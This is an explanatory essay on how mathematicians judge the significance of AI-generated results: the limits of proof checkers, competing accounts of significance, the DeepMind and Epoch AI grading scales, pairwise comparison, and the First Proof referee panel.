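# Expert review as the measure of significance in AI-generated mathematics

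## What a proof checker leaves undecided

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, one step at a time. Lean, a widely used one, reports no errors for a one-line proof that n + 0 = n for every whole number n. It reports the same for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians failed to prove for more than 350 years, so its output doesn't show which theorem is more significant. According to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days in 2026, largely autonomously.

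Results that pass a proof checker can still differ in significance, which is how much a result matters to mathematics. Correctness is whether the proof establishes the stated theorem, and novelty is whether the result or its method was absent from earlier work. No software certifies significance. Mathematicians judge it through panels, side-by-side comparisons and public comment, all of which count as "expert review". They have a growing amount of work to judge. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) describes a single month of claimed breakthroughs in AI-generated work on many famous problems, including work on four of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems.

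For most of the history of mathematics, nobody needed a separate procedure for judging whether a result was significant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) attributes this to the painstaking effort that rigorous proofs required. Mathematicians therefore worked on problems their community already found interesting, and the literature grew slowly enough for misjudgements to correct themselves. That filter disappears when proofs take little effort to produce. In the extreme case, the "British Museum algorithm" of the 1950s would derive every consequence of the axioms, one after another. Gangloff remarks that it yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics, although every line of it is true.

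### What the assistant certifies

Checking a theorem in Lean or a similar system takes three steps. First, a person or a language model translates the informal claim into a formal statement. Next, a person or a model supplies a proof, usually through "tactics", commands that break the current goal into simpler ones. Finally, the system passes the proof that the tactics generate to its kernel, the core program that checks each inference against the rules of the logic, so mistakes in the tactics do no harm. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and the library results the proof uses.

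A proof checker's guarantee covers only the exact file it checked, in the environment where it ran. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Terence Tao among its senior authors, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that the guarantee does not cover whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the result is new, or whether it is significant.

The first gap is between a formal statement and the informal one it is meant to express. Suppose someone wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture, an open problem which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart. They write that for every N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. Because they forgot to require that p and q be different, taking both to be the same prime satisfies the statement, which now says only that there are infinitely many primes, a fact Euclid knew. Lean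 would accept a short proof, and a careless reader would take it for a proof of the conjecture. Such errors are a routine concern when language models do the translation, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a translation can compile, and even be provable, while changing the meaning of its source. Trained models can now score how well a formal statement matches an informal one. That may save reviewers time, but it does not establish that the two mean the same, so a mathematician still has to read the formal statement.

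A proof assistant cannot establish whether a result is new, because it has access only to its own library and not to the rest of the literature. A result can also be only partly new. GPT-f, an early language-model prover, contributed 23 shorter proofs of known theorems to the main library of the proof system Metamath. Originality is harder to judge in the case of the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) recounts how an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing point sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. The disproof was new, but Gangloff notes that its ingredients were, in hindsight, all in the literature. Someone who knows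 the field has to decide how much originality to credit to the combination.

Mathematical work can be significant without being correct. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) takes Henri Poincaré as its main example. While founding algebraic topology, from 1895 onwards, Poincaré asserted that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same homology (a standard algebraic summary of a space's holes) as one. This is false, and working out why led him to a counterexample and then to the repaired version, the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of the conjecture brought three Fields Medals, plus a fourth medal and a million-dollar prize, both of which the winner declined. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that a wrong proof justifies nothing by itself, but argue that it can lead to new mathematics. A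 proof checker would not detect this kind of significance, since it would have rejected Poincaré's argument while accepting a trivial result such as n + 0 = n.

### What mathematicians have meant by significance

The classic account of what makes a theorem serious is G. H. Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). Hardy argued that a theorem's seriousness lies in the ideas it connects, and that these ideas must be general and deep. A general idea enters into many other constructions and proofs. To explain depth, Hardy pictured mathematical ideas as lying in strata, with some results reachable only through ideas from a layer below the one in which they are stated. He also held that a beautiful theorem and its proof combine unexpectedness with inevitability and economy. As an example that fails the test, he gave the fact that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers, palindromes aside,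 that are whole multiples of their reversals (8712 is 4 × 2178). This fact is true, checkable and mildly surprising, but it does not lead to further mathematics.

William Thurston, a Fields medallist in geometry, emphasized understanding in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". In a passage that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, he described mathematicians as "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". He compared people who want answers to a computer novice who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the printout was not what they wanted. He also thought that giving credit theorem by theorem slows mathematics down, because it hides how much each proof depends on understanding picked up from other people.

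Tao's 2007 essay "What is good mathematics?" lists about twenty qualities, among them problem-solving, technique, insight, exposition, taste, elegance, usefulness and depth. He considered the list incomplete and saw no natural way to rank work that excels in one quality against work that excels in another.

These accounts can lead to different judgements of the same result. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. This settled a famous problem, which counts heavily under several of Tao's headings. But the proof relied on a massive computation and was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness and arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem is true, which the computation did not explain. Mathematicians have since formalised the proof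 in a proof assistant, which removes any remaining doubt about the computation but does not provide the understanding Thurston said people wanted. A judge who values definitive answers and one who values insight could rate this theorem very differently, and neither would be wrong.

### In the theorem, or in its use

A disagreement about what makes a theorem significant underlies the lists. One view, roughly Hardy's, is that significance depends on the ideas the theorem connects and on its consequences, whether or not anyone has noticed them. The other view is that it depends on what a community of mathematicians does with the theorem.

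History offers some support for the second view. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois reached the same result a few years later through a theory of symmetries. The October essay observes that Abel's proof is essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. If significance depended only on the theorem, the two should have had similar influence. A defender of the first view can answer that Galois proved much more than Abel did, so their ideas differed even where their conclusions agreed. That seems right, but it moves significance from the statement to the surrounding theory, whose value a proof assistant does not measure.

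Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, takes an extreme form of the second view, arguing that solutions matter less to mathematicians than the act of solving. His evidence is that departments invite people to speak on whatever they last proved, regardless of its importance, and that mathematicians prize hard problems such as the Riemann hypothesis partly because they generate more research. These customs are real and show that mathematicians value the activity, but they are compatible with valuing theorems too.

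Weatherall and Wolfson make the more careful argument that even a perfectly sound AI proof is "of no value at all" except insofar as it stimulates the kind of engagement that mathematicians' own work stimulates. They define the "epistemic value" of a proof as its fitness for the roles that proofs play in mathematicians' practice, and they hold that this practice aims to understand mathematical structures. A valuable proof must therefore concern something mathematicians find interesting and help them understand it. They then imagine a system that appears to meet both conditions. It states plausible definitions, proves conjectures about them, writes everything up readably and predicts what experts will call interesting. They still deny that its output is a contribution in itself. A system fitted to the judgements of one fixed group would keep extrapolating from those judgements while real mathematicians'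 interests changed. Constant human feedback would fix that, but they argue that the theorems would still arise for the wrong reasons, outside the process in which one person's understanding prompts another's question.

An anonymous reviewer of Weatherall and Wolfson's paper objected that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture is surely worth more to mathematics than the work of a lone genius who solves the same problem and tells nobody. They agree, because they see mathematics as a group activity, and say that the AI proof gets its value by becoming part of that activity.

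A stronger reply starts from results that mathematicians use without fully grasping. Moradifam points to the four-colour theorem and to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof no single person is expected to hold in mind. Weatherall and Wolfson allow that knowing a theorem to be true can have value even without a digestible proof, because other proofs may need it. Refutations are a clearer example. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three and above. The conjecture was that a polynomial map of complex space which can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere at once. Weinreich, a critic of AI mathematics, reports that anyone can verify the counterexample by hand, though it is much harder to see where it came from. Anyone trying to prove the conjecture in those dimensions had reason to stop that day, even before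 mathematicians understood the counterexample's origin.

The reply defeats the strong form of the argument but is less effective against the weaker form, because a defender can count the abandoned proof attempts and the tens of follow-up papers that appeared within a week as the required engagement. But if the exception is that broad, it covers every result that anyone uses, and the two views differ only over proofs that nobody has read yet. On Hardy's view, such a proof may already be significant, and a reviewer is estimating that existing significance. On Thurston's view, the reviewer is predicting what colleagues will make of the proof. The verdict can be wrong on either view, though different evidence would show it.

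### Why no formula has replaced the expert

Since the 1970s, people have looked for signs of mathematical significance that a computer could detect, which might make the reviewer dispensable. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) surveyed five programs that invented concepts and conjectures, and extracted six measures of interestingness: empirical plausibility, novelty, surprisingness, applicability, comprehensibility and utility for a task the user sets. Human taste still played a part. AM, the earliest of the five programs, had 43 rules for rating a concept, but 33 of them only passed on interest from another concept, and the user could supply that interest by stopping the program and naming a concept. Colton and colleagues concluded that judging far-reaching implications often takes expert knowledge. They noted that Fermat's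 Last Theorem could easily have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easier to prove.

Recent systems learn a measure of interestingness instead of using one written by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve small programs that score mathematical concepts and so steer an automated explorer. Each program was scored by how many concepts the explorer found from a preset list of well-known ones. This rewards the rediscovery of what people already value, and a valuable concept missing from the list would add nothing to the score.

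Gangloff studied human choices directly. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, records which theorems its contributors list as the main results of a file, which appear on curated lists, and which have names. Gangloff fitted a weighted sum of features to those choices, using features available as soon as a theorem has a proof, such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it. When a theorem that people singled out is paired with one from the same subfield that they did not, the fitted score ranks the singled-out theorem higher in 78% of pairs for main results and in 83% for listed and for named theorems, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratio of proof length to statement length, a common stand-in for interest, gives 67 to 69% alone. Data on how often later proofs use a theorem did not improve the predictions.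 This is modest support for Hardy's side, because it means that much of what people single out is visible in the theorem and its proof from the start. For definitions, however, later use was a better predictor of people's choices than form.

The method is weaker on the kinds of results for which a reviewer of AI output would need it. On ordinary research papers, which lack formal proofs, features of the statement alone predicted which result appeared in the introduction in only 53% of pairs. Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and routine generalisations. After features that leaked hindsight were removed, the method identified the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice, and this small gain did not carry over to new kinds of variant. A machine that generates theorems in bulk will produce many such near-copies.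 Mathlib also contains only theorems that somebody thought worth formalising, so separating its headline results from its lemmas is easier than separating mathematics from the output of a British Museum algorithm.

Weatherall and Wolfson's worry that interests change also applies here. Gangloff's model, trained on the curated lists as they stood at a past date, ranked the theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years at around the 88th percentile. But most of those additions were standard textbook material, so the test shows that the model can predict curators' habits more than the direction of research. The human choices behind the scores are also distorted. Mathematicians name and cite the results of well-known colleagues more often than equally interesting results by obscure ones, and a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. The choices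 also don't come with reasons. Gangloff suggests supplementing them with direct ratings, in which experts compare matched pairs of results and say which is more interesting.

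## Turning a judgement of significance into a grade or a ranking

Comparing hundreds of AI-generated results, or tracking one system's progress over a year, requires expert opinion in a form that fits in a table. One option is to grade each result on a fixed scale. Another is to rank results against each other, usually from judgements about pairs. A popular shortcut is to ask whether a result settles an open problem that mathematicians already thought important, and to use the problem's standing as the grade.

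### Two scales for AI results

Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for grading results, partly to counter hype, in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). The paper presents Aletheia, a system that drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They argue that exaggerated claims about AI spread unchecked because only a handful of people may be able to evaluate a given result. Their scale borrows from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, but it has two axes. The autonomy axis runs from H (mainly human work) through C (human and AI both contribute something essential) to A (the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention). The significance axis runs from 0 to 4 and does not depend on how the result was produced. A result graded A1 is therefore essentially autonomous and of minor novelty.

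Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, grades problems instead of results. Its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, and *About FrontierMath* sorts them into four tiers by how significant a solution would be.

| Scale | Grade | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 0, Negligible novelty | "Suitable for Olympiad contests or Ph.D. student exercises" |
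| | 1, Minor novelty | New, but with techniques and novelty below what a professional paper needs |
| | 2, Publication grade | Good enough for "a research journal in good standing", under ordinary peer review |
| | 3, Major advance | "At the highest level of typical human results", meaning a paper in one of the top five general journals |
| | 4, Landmark breakthrough | A result "of generational importance and influence" |
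| Epoch AI | Moderately Interesting | "posed at least 10 years ago"; at least two independent teams have worked on it; it connects to broader questions, but no large research programme makes it a priority |
| | Solid Result | Strong researchers in the field would be pleased if "their median output addressed problems of this caliber"; little interest outside the subfield |
| | Major Advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, "would take note" and probably learn roughly how the solution works |
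| | Breakthrough | The median mathematician, whatever their own field, "would want to know about this result" |

Feng and colleagues graded their own system's output. They hold that only experts in a result's domain can assign its level of significance, and their team included such experts. The mathematicians who contributed problems to Epoch AI's pilot version characterised the significance of their own problems before anyone had solved them. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews submissions for notability. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

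The autonomy axis has proved useful outside DeepMind. Epoch AI at first credited each solution either to AI or to humans. In August 2026 it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23 (a finite group of symmetries), after one of the solvers said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning sharply from the AI's. According to the changelog of its *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label the following month for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. This label is close to DeepMind's level C.

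The two scales use different criteria for significance. Epoch AI's top three tiers depend on how widely interest would spread, from a subfield to a broad area to the whole of mathematics. Feng and colleagues use novelty for their bottom two levels, which journals would publish the work for the middle two, and influence for the top one. They tied Level 3 to five named journals because almost all mathematicians agree on which five are the best, and they expected a list of any other length to be disputed.

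### The same results on both scales

Several of the graded results answer questions from a database of Paul Erdős's problems that Bloom maintains. Feng and colleagues graded Aletheia's solutions to problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 as A0 and its solution to problem 1051 as A1. They gave A2 to a paper that computes "eigenweights", constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia found all the mathematics in that paper, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the people who had posed the question. Feng and colleagues had submitted their Level 2 papers to journals, so the grade was then a forecast of what referees would decide.

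Epoch AI has not graded these results, but a literal reading of its lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", could admit problem 1051 and exclude the eigenweights question, even though DeepMind's scale places the eigenweights paper above the solution to problem 1051. Problem 1051 appeared in a 1980 book by Erdős and Ronald Graham, so it meets the tier's ten-year condition. The eigenweights question arose in recent work by one team, so it fails both that condition and the requirement of two independent teams. It might still count as a "Solid Result", since that description mentions neither age nor earlier attempts, but the definitions do not make clear whether a problem in a higher tier must also meet the conditions of the lowest one.

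Epoch AI has also applied a test closer to DeepMind's. In March 2026 it removed a problem that an AI had helped to solve, because it had concluded that no solution would be publishable on its own. Problem 1051 would not meet that standard either.

The scales differ in how soon an expert can give their top grades. Feng and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that, as far as they knew, no autonomous result had come close to the standard of the top five journals. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and by July Epoch AI was citing the work on that problem as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. On the day such a result appears, a mathematician can decide whether colleagues would want to hear about it. But a Level 3 grade depends on a journal's decision, which in mathematics typically takes more than a year, and Level 4 requires influence, which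 takes longer still. Feng and colleagues suggest the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples of Level 4, and nobody now disputes the standing of either.

### What goes wrong with grades

The numbers on a scale like DeepMind's are ordinal, which means that they put results in order but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Suppose one system produces two Level 2 papers, while another produces one result at Level 4 and one at Level 0. Both systems average 2, although only the second has changed mathematics for a generation. Averages appeal to anyone who wants a single number to plot over time, but counting the results at each level avoids the problem.

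The levels also cover very unequal ranges of significance. Feng and colleagues made Level 2 wide enough to hold the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential ones. They deliberately avoided a finer scale because it would have drawn them into grading their human colleagues. They warn the public not to read an A2 or C2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians, and they consider their own five Level 2 papers to vary widely in significance and difficulty. With so wide a level, the scale can't show most of the improvement anyone would want to track. A system could progress from the weakest publishable paper to work just below the standard of the top five journals and receive the same grade throughout.

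Experts also judge from within their own field. The "Solid Result" tier depends on what a strong researcher in the area would be happy with, and this varies because a good researcher may publish several short papers a year in one area and a single long one every few years in another. Two experts could both follow the instructions correctly and give the same tier to results of very different weight. The higher tiers are harder to judge because they depend on what people outside the field would care about. A specialist is the best judge of how difficult a result was, but not necessarily a good judge of whether mathematicians in other fields would want to hear about it. Bloom writes in his commentary for Epoch AI that mathematical tastes differ widely, even within the three-person editorial board, and that the most one can realistically ask is that each problem interest at least some mathematicians.

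A grade can also be attached to the wrong thing. Epoch AI assigns its tiers to problems, so every solution to a problem gets the same tier. One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude with a solution. A program can check such a matrix almost instantly, but the problem's tier would be the same whether the matrix came from a new theory that produces many others or from a clever search that works only once. Epoch AI says it can point out unexpectedly interesting features of a solution, but it does so in prose beside the grade.

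DeepMind's scale grades results starting with their novelty, so it has no obvious place for a new proof of a known result. When a DeepMind model calculated one family of eigenweights, the mathematicians who had already worked out the answer preferred its solution and replaced their own proofs with it, but this improvement produced no new theorem. The paper as a whole received H2, in which the 2 describes the entire paper and the H records that the AI's part in it was minor, so the grade does not mean that an AI did something publishable. The lowest grade, Level 0 or "negligible novelty", is ambiguous because it can describe either a new result that is too easy to matter or a result that isn't new. Feng and colleagues gave Level 0 to Aletheia's solution of problem 935, which turned out to repeat one already in the literature, but they left problem 397 ungraded for the same reason.

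### The open problem as a stand-in

Given these difficulties, people understandably look at the problem instead. If mathematicians agreed that a question was important before any AI answered it, nobody can accuse them of inflating its importance to flatter the AI or playing it down to protect themselves. The clearest case is the Millennium Prize list. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 as the hardest and most important of the time, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern the flow of fluids. When OpenAI claimed a solution on 8 September 2026, that judgement was 26 years old. Failed attempts are also evidence, since a problem that has defeated capable people is probably not trivial. This method also takes little of experts' time, because they assess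 a problem once and Epoch AI's programs can then check any number of attempted solutions without a mathematician reading each one.

For less famous problems, though, "open" often means that nobody has looked. The DeepMind team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's database then listed as open, and concluded that many had stayed unsolved because they were obscure rather than hard. Problem 1089 had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aletheia found the first known full or partial solutions to four of the problems, but DeepMind's experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper by itself, so the fact that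 Erdős posed a question is little evidence that its answer matters.

Experts also revise their view of a problem once someone has solved it. The first problem in Epoch AI's collection that an AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Its proposer, Will Brian, had placed it in the "Moderately Interesting" tier. According to the announcement as reprinted by Human Progress, Brian and Paul Larson had stated it in a 2019 paper but failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro found a solution, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem, having decided "in hindsight" that it fell below the minimum bar for notability. That may well have been right, since a conjecture from 2019 fails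 the ten-year condition, although Epoch AI did not say which condition the problem had missed. But if experts can withdraw a grade after an AI has solved the problem, the grade was not fixed in advance, and knowing that several models can solve a problem makes it hard to remember why it seemed worth including.

Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check, which favours questions that ask for a specific object or algorithm. It acknowledges that this rules out very many important questions, skews the collection towards combinatorics and number theory, and may happen to suit AI. The tiers grade the importance of the problems in the collection but don't measure how much of what mathematicians care about lies outside it.

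The best-known objection comes from a joint declaration that 25 winners of the Fields Medal published on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that it had grown out of about a week of discussion among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for a wider consultation. They then invited others to sign, and by 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

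The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark. In a passage that appears in Romanian translation in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they write that famous problems served as landmarks because solving one had always been a clear sign that somebody had found new ideas and methods, which the community then studied at length. Solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A company that aims directly at the proxy can obtain a solution without the understanding that used to come with it, and the medallists fear that mass-producing true or false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

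The Navier–Stokes claim fits this description fairly well. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model worked on the problem for 88 hours, with thousands of AI agents running in parallel. The resulting paper is 166 pages long and, according to Hindustan Times, contains little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give. Few problems have higher standing, so a correct proof would count as a "Breakthrough" under Epoch AI's wording, whether or not anyone learns a new method from it.

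Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees with much of it but rejects its claim about the primary goal. He sees mathematicians as lying on a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and value problems as a means. He worries that the declaration implies a large share of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament. For mathematicians at the problem-solving end, solving a famous problem is a good part of what matters, so the problem's standing is quite a good proxy for significance. For those at the understanding end, the problem's standing measures something that used to accompany significance.

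Gowers also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Gowers failed, but discovered that if you take the nth powers of the whole numbers, then the differences between neighbours, then the differences of those, and so on, you eventually reach a constant sequence, and understood difference sequences better from then on. The medallists likewise say that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. A record of solved and unsolved problems would not include what Gowers learned, so solved problems were an incomplete proxy for understanding even before AI arrived.

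Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic in Proofs and Prompts. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes, as it did with computer-assisted proofs and with arguments too long for any one person to absorb. A community of mathematicians may need to interpret what an AI produces, which Nguyen doesn't consider necessarily a defect. Nguyen may be right, but if the understanding arrives only after other people have interpreted the proof, the fact that an AI solved the problem can't be used to measure how much understanding there will be.

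The medallists are persuasive on that narrower point. An open problem's standing is decent evidence of how many people will care about the answer. It was also evidence about the ideas in the proof, but only because human solvers usually needed new ideas to solve hard problems. When an AI solves the problem, somebody has to read the proof to judge its ideas. That judgement will sometimes be favourable, as with the eigenweights paper, whose methods came from another field.

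### Asking which of two results is better

In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two results and says which is more significant, without having to decide what "publication grade" means or where "solid" ends. The judge's own standard also matters less, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree that A is more significant than B while disagreeing about the grade of each.

Turning such choices into scores takes a statistical model. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each result i a score a_i, and it assumes that the chance of a judge preferring result i to result j is

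P(i beats j) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(a_j)).

Two results with equal scores each win half the time. The odds in favour of i, P(i beats j)/P(j beats i), are exp(a_i − a_j), so the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If six of eight judges prefer A to B, the estimated odds are 6 to 2, or 3 to 1, and the estimated gap is ln 3, about 1.10.

With only eight judges, however, that gap is uncertain. Its standard error is the square root of 1/6 + 1/2, about 0.82, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.7 and includes the possibility that B is the better result. If every judge had tossed a coin, six or more of the eight would still have chosen A about 14% of the time. If all eight had preferred A, the estimated gap would be infinite unless comparisons with other results or an added statistical assumption kept it finite.

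The model is practical because it does not need a judgement on every pair. A hundred results form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, far too many for busy experts to compare. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A would beat C at 9 to 1, even if no judge has compared them. A modest sample of pairs can therefore place all hundred results on one scale, as long as chains of comparisons connect them.

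Evidence on how large the sample must be comes from education, where examiners call the method comparative judgement and use it to assess work that is hard to mark against a scheme. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Ian Jones and Lara Alcock had 194 first-year undergraduates compare one another's written answers on calculus. They found that two separate groups of student judges produced similar rankings. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), by San Verhavert and colleagues, pooled 49 educational assessments in mathematics and other subjects. It found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the pieces of work, and 26 to 37 comparisons for 0.90. Each comparison covers two pieces, so a hundred results would take 500 to 700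 judgements for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

Those figures are probably optimistic for research mathematics. Students' answers to the same question range from very poor to excellent, so judges can quickly decide which is better in most pairs. AI-generated results that have passed a proof checker and a first screening may be much closer in significance, and ranking them would then take more comparisons. Each judge would also need to understand two results instead of one.

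The more basic obstacle is that few people can compare a result in number theory with one in geometry. Fifty results from each field form 2,450 pairs within a field and 2,500 pairs across the two, so more than half of all possible comparisons need a judge who knows both fields. Without any of these comparisons, the data split into two separate rankings. Adding 5 to the score of every geometry result would not change how well the model fits the judges' choices, so the scores cannot show whether the best geometry result is more significant than the worst one in number theory. A few judges who know both fields can connect the two rankings, but then the relative standing of the two sets of results depends on the taste of those few people.

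The same property limits what the scores mean within a single field. The model estimates only differences, so a hundred trivial theorems could yield the same spread of scores as a hundred important ones. To compare the batch with anything outside it, the organisers have to include results whose standing is already settled, such as a routine published paper and a celebrated one, and see where the new results fall between them. Choosing those reference points reopens some of the disputes that pairwise comparison was supposed to avoid.

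The model also assumes that significance is a single quantity that all judges perceive with some noise, which is false if Gowers is right about the spectrum. Imagine three judges who care most about solving problems, understanding and usefulness, respectively. The first ranks three results A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three results the same score, as it would if the judges had no preferences. The organisers can detect such a cycle by looking at the individual choices, and they can fit separate scores for each kind of judge, but each set of scores then needs its own comparisons.

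## How a panel of mathematicians reaches a verdict

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its second batch, from June 2026, is among the best-documented cases of a panel judging AI-generated proofs. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the systems' training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. In the first batch, an informal one in February, the organisers posted ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week and didn't grade the answers. For the second, they ran every system themselves, recruited 30 referees and published their reports, so readers can see how opinions about a proof became a verdict.

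### From problem to verdict

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians in many fields for problems that take a nonstandard insight to solve and have proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. Before the test, each contributor also wrote a statement about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The organisers call these statements "pre-registered", as in medical trials, where researchers commit to a plan before they see any data. Because the difficulty is already in writing, a contributor can't quietly revise it after an AI solves the problem.

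The contributors then tried their problems on several strong models, with a limit of 30 minutes. This eliminated two candidate problems. A model's answer showed that one reduced immediately to a known result, and the other followed quickly from a paper found in a model's search. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the benchmark, but the trials did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later took part. One expert also checked each human solution for clarity and correctness.

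Four systems entered. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call existing models many times to draft and check a proof. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt and no human help. Errors on OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade instead of 40.

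The editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only they knew which system had produced each one. The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and the organisers confirmed three for each problem. Most of the grading took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked to the editors. Referees could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own judgments. The editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution one of four grades.

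| Verdict | Meaning | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections concern style | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

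Only the top two grades counted as a pass, so the most important line was between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked where it lay, the organisers told them to suppose that a mathematician who knows the area writes a fix for the solution's mathematical error or gap. The solution needed minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough in that fix not to need to see it, and major revisions otherwise. This is a better instruction than "decide how serious the gap is", because the referee only has to imagine doing something that referees do all the time. Epoch AI's tiers are harder to apply because they require predicting what other mathematicians would care about.

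One referee found an unclear step in the UCLA harness's solution to Problem 2, but the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the solution passed. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 had a coherent strategy but did not prove its central technical result. One referee wrote that the approach does work, but that this is "by no means obvious or routine", and the verdict was major revisions.

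The organisers also required that a comprehensible and correct solution receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The referees of Problem 7 agreed that the UCLA harness's solution would not meet publication standards, but it passed because the argument was correct. "Minor revisions" from this panel is therefore a weaker endorsement than the same words from a journal, and a pass does not mean that a solution is "publication grade" on DeepMind's scale.

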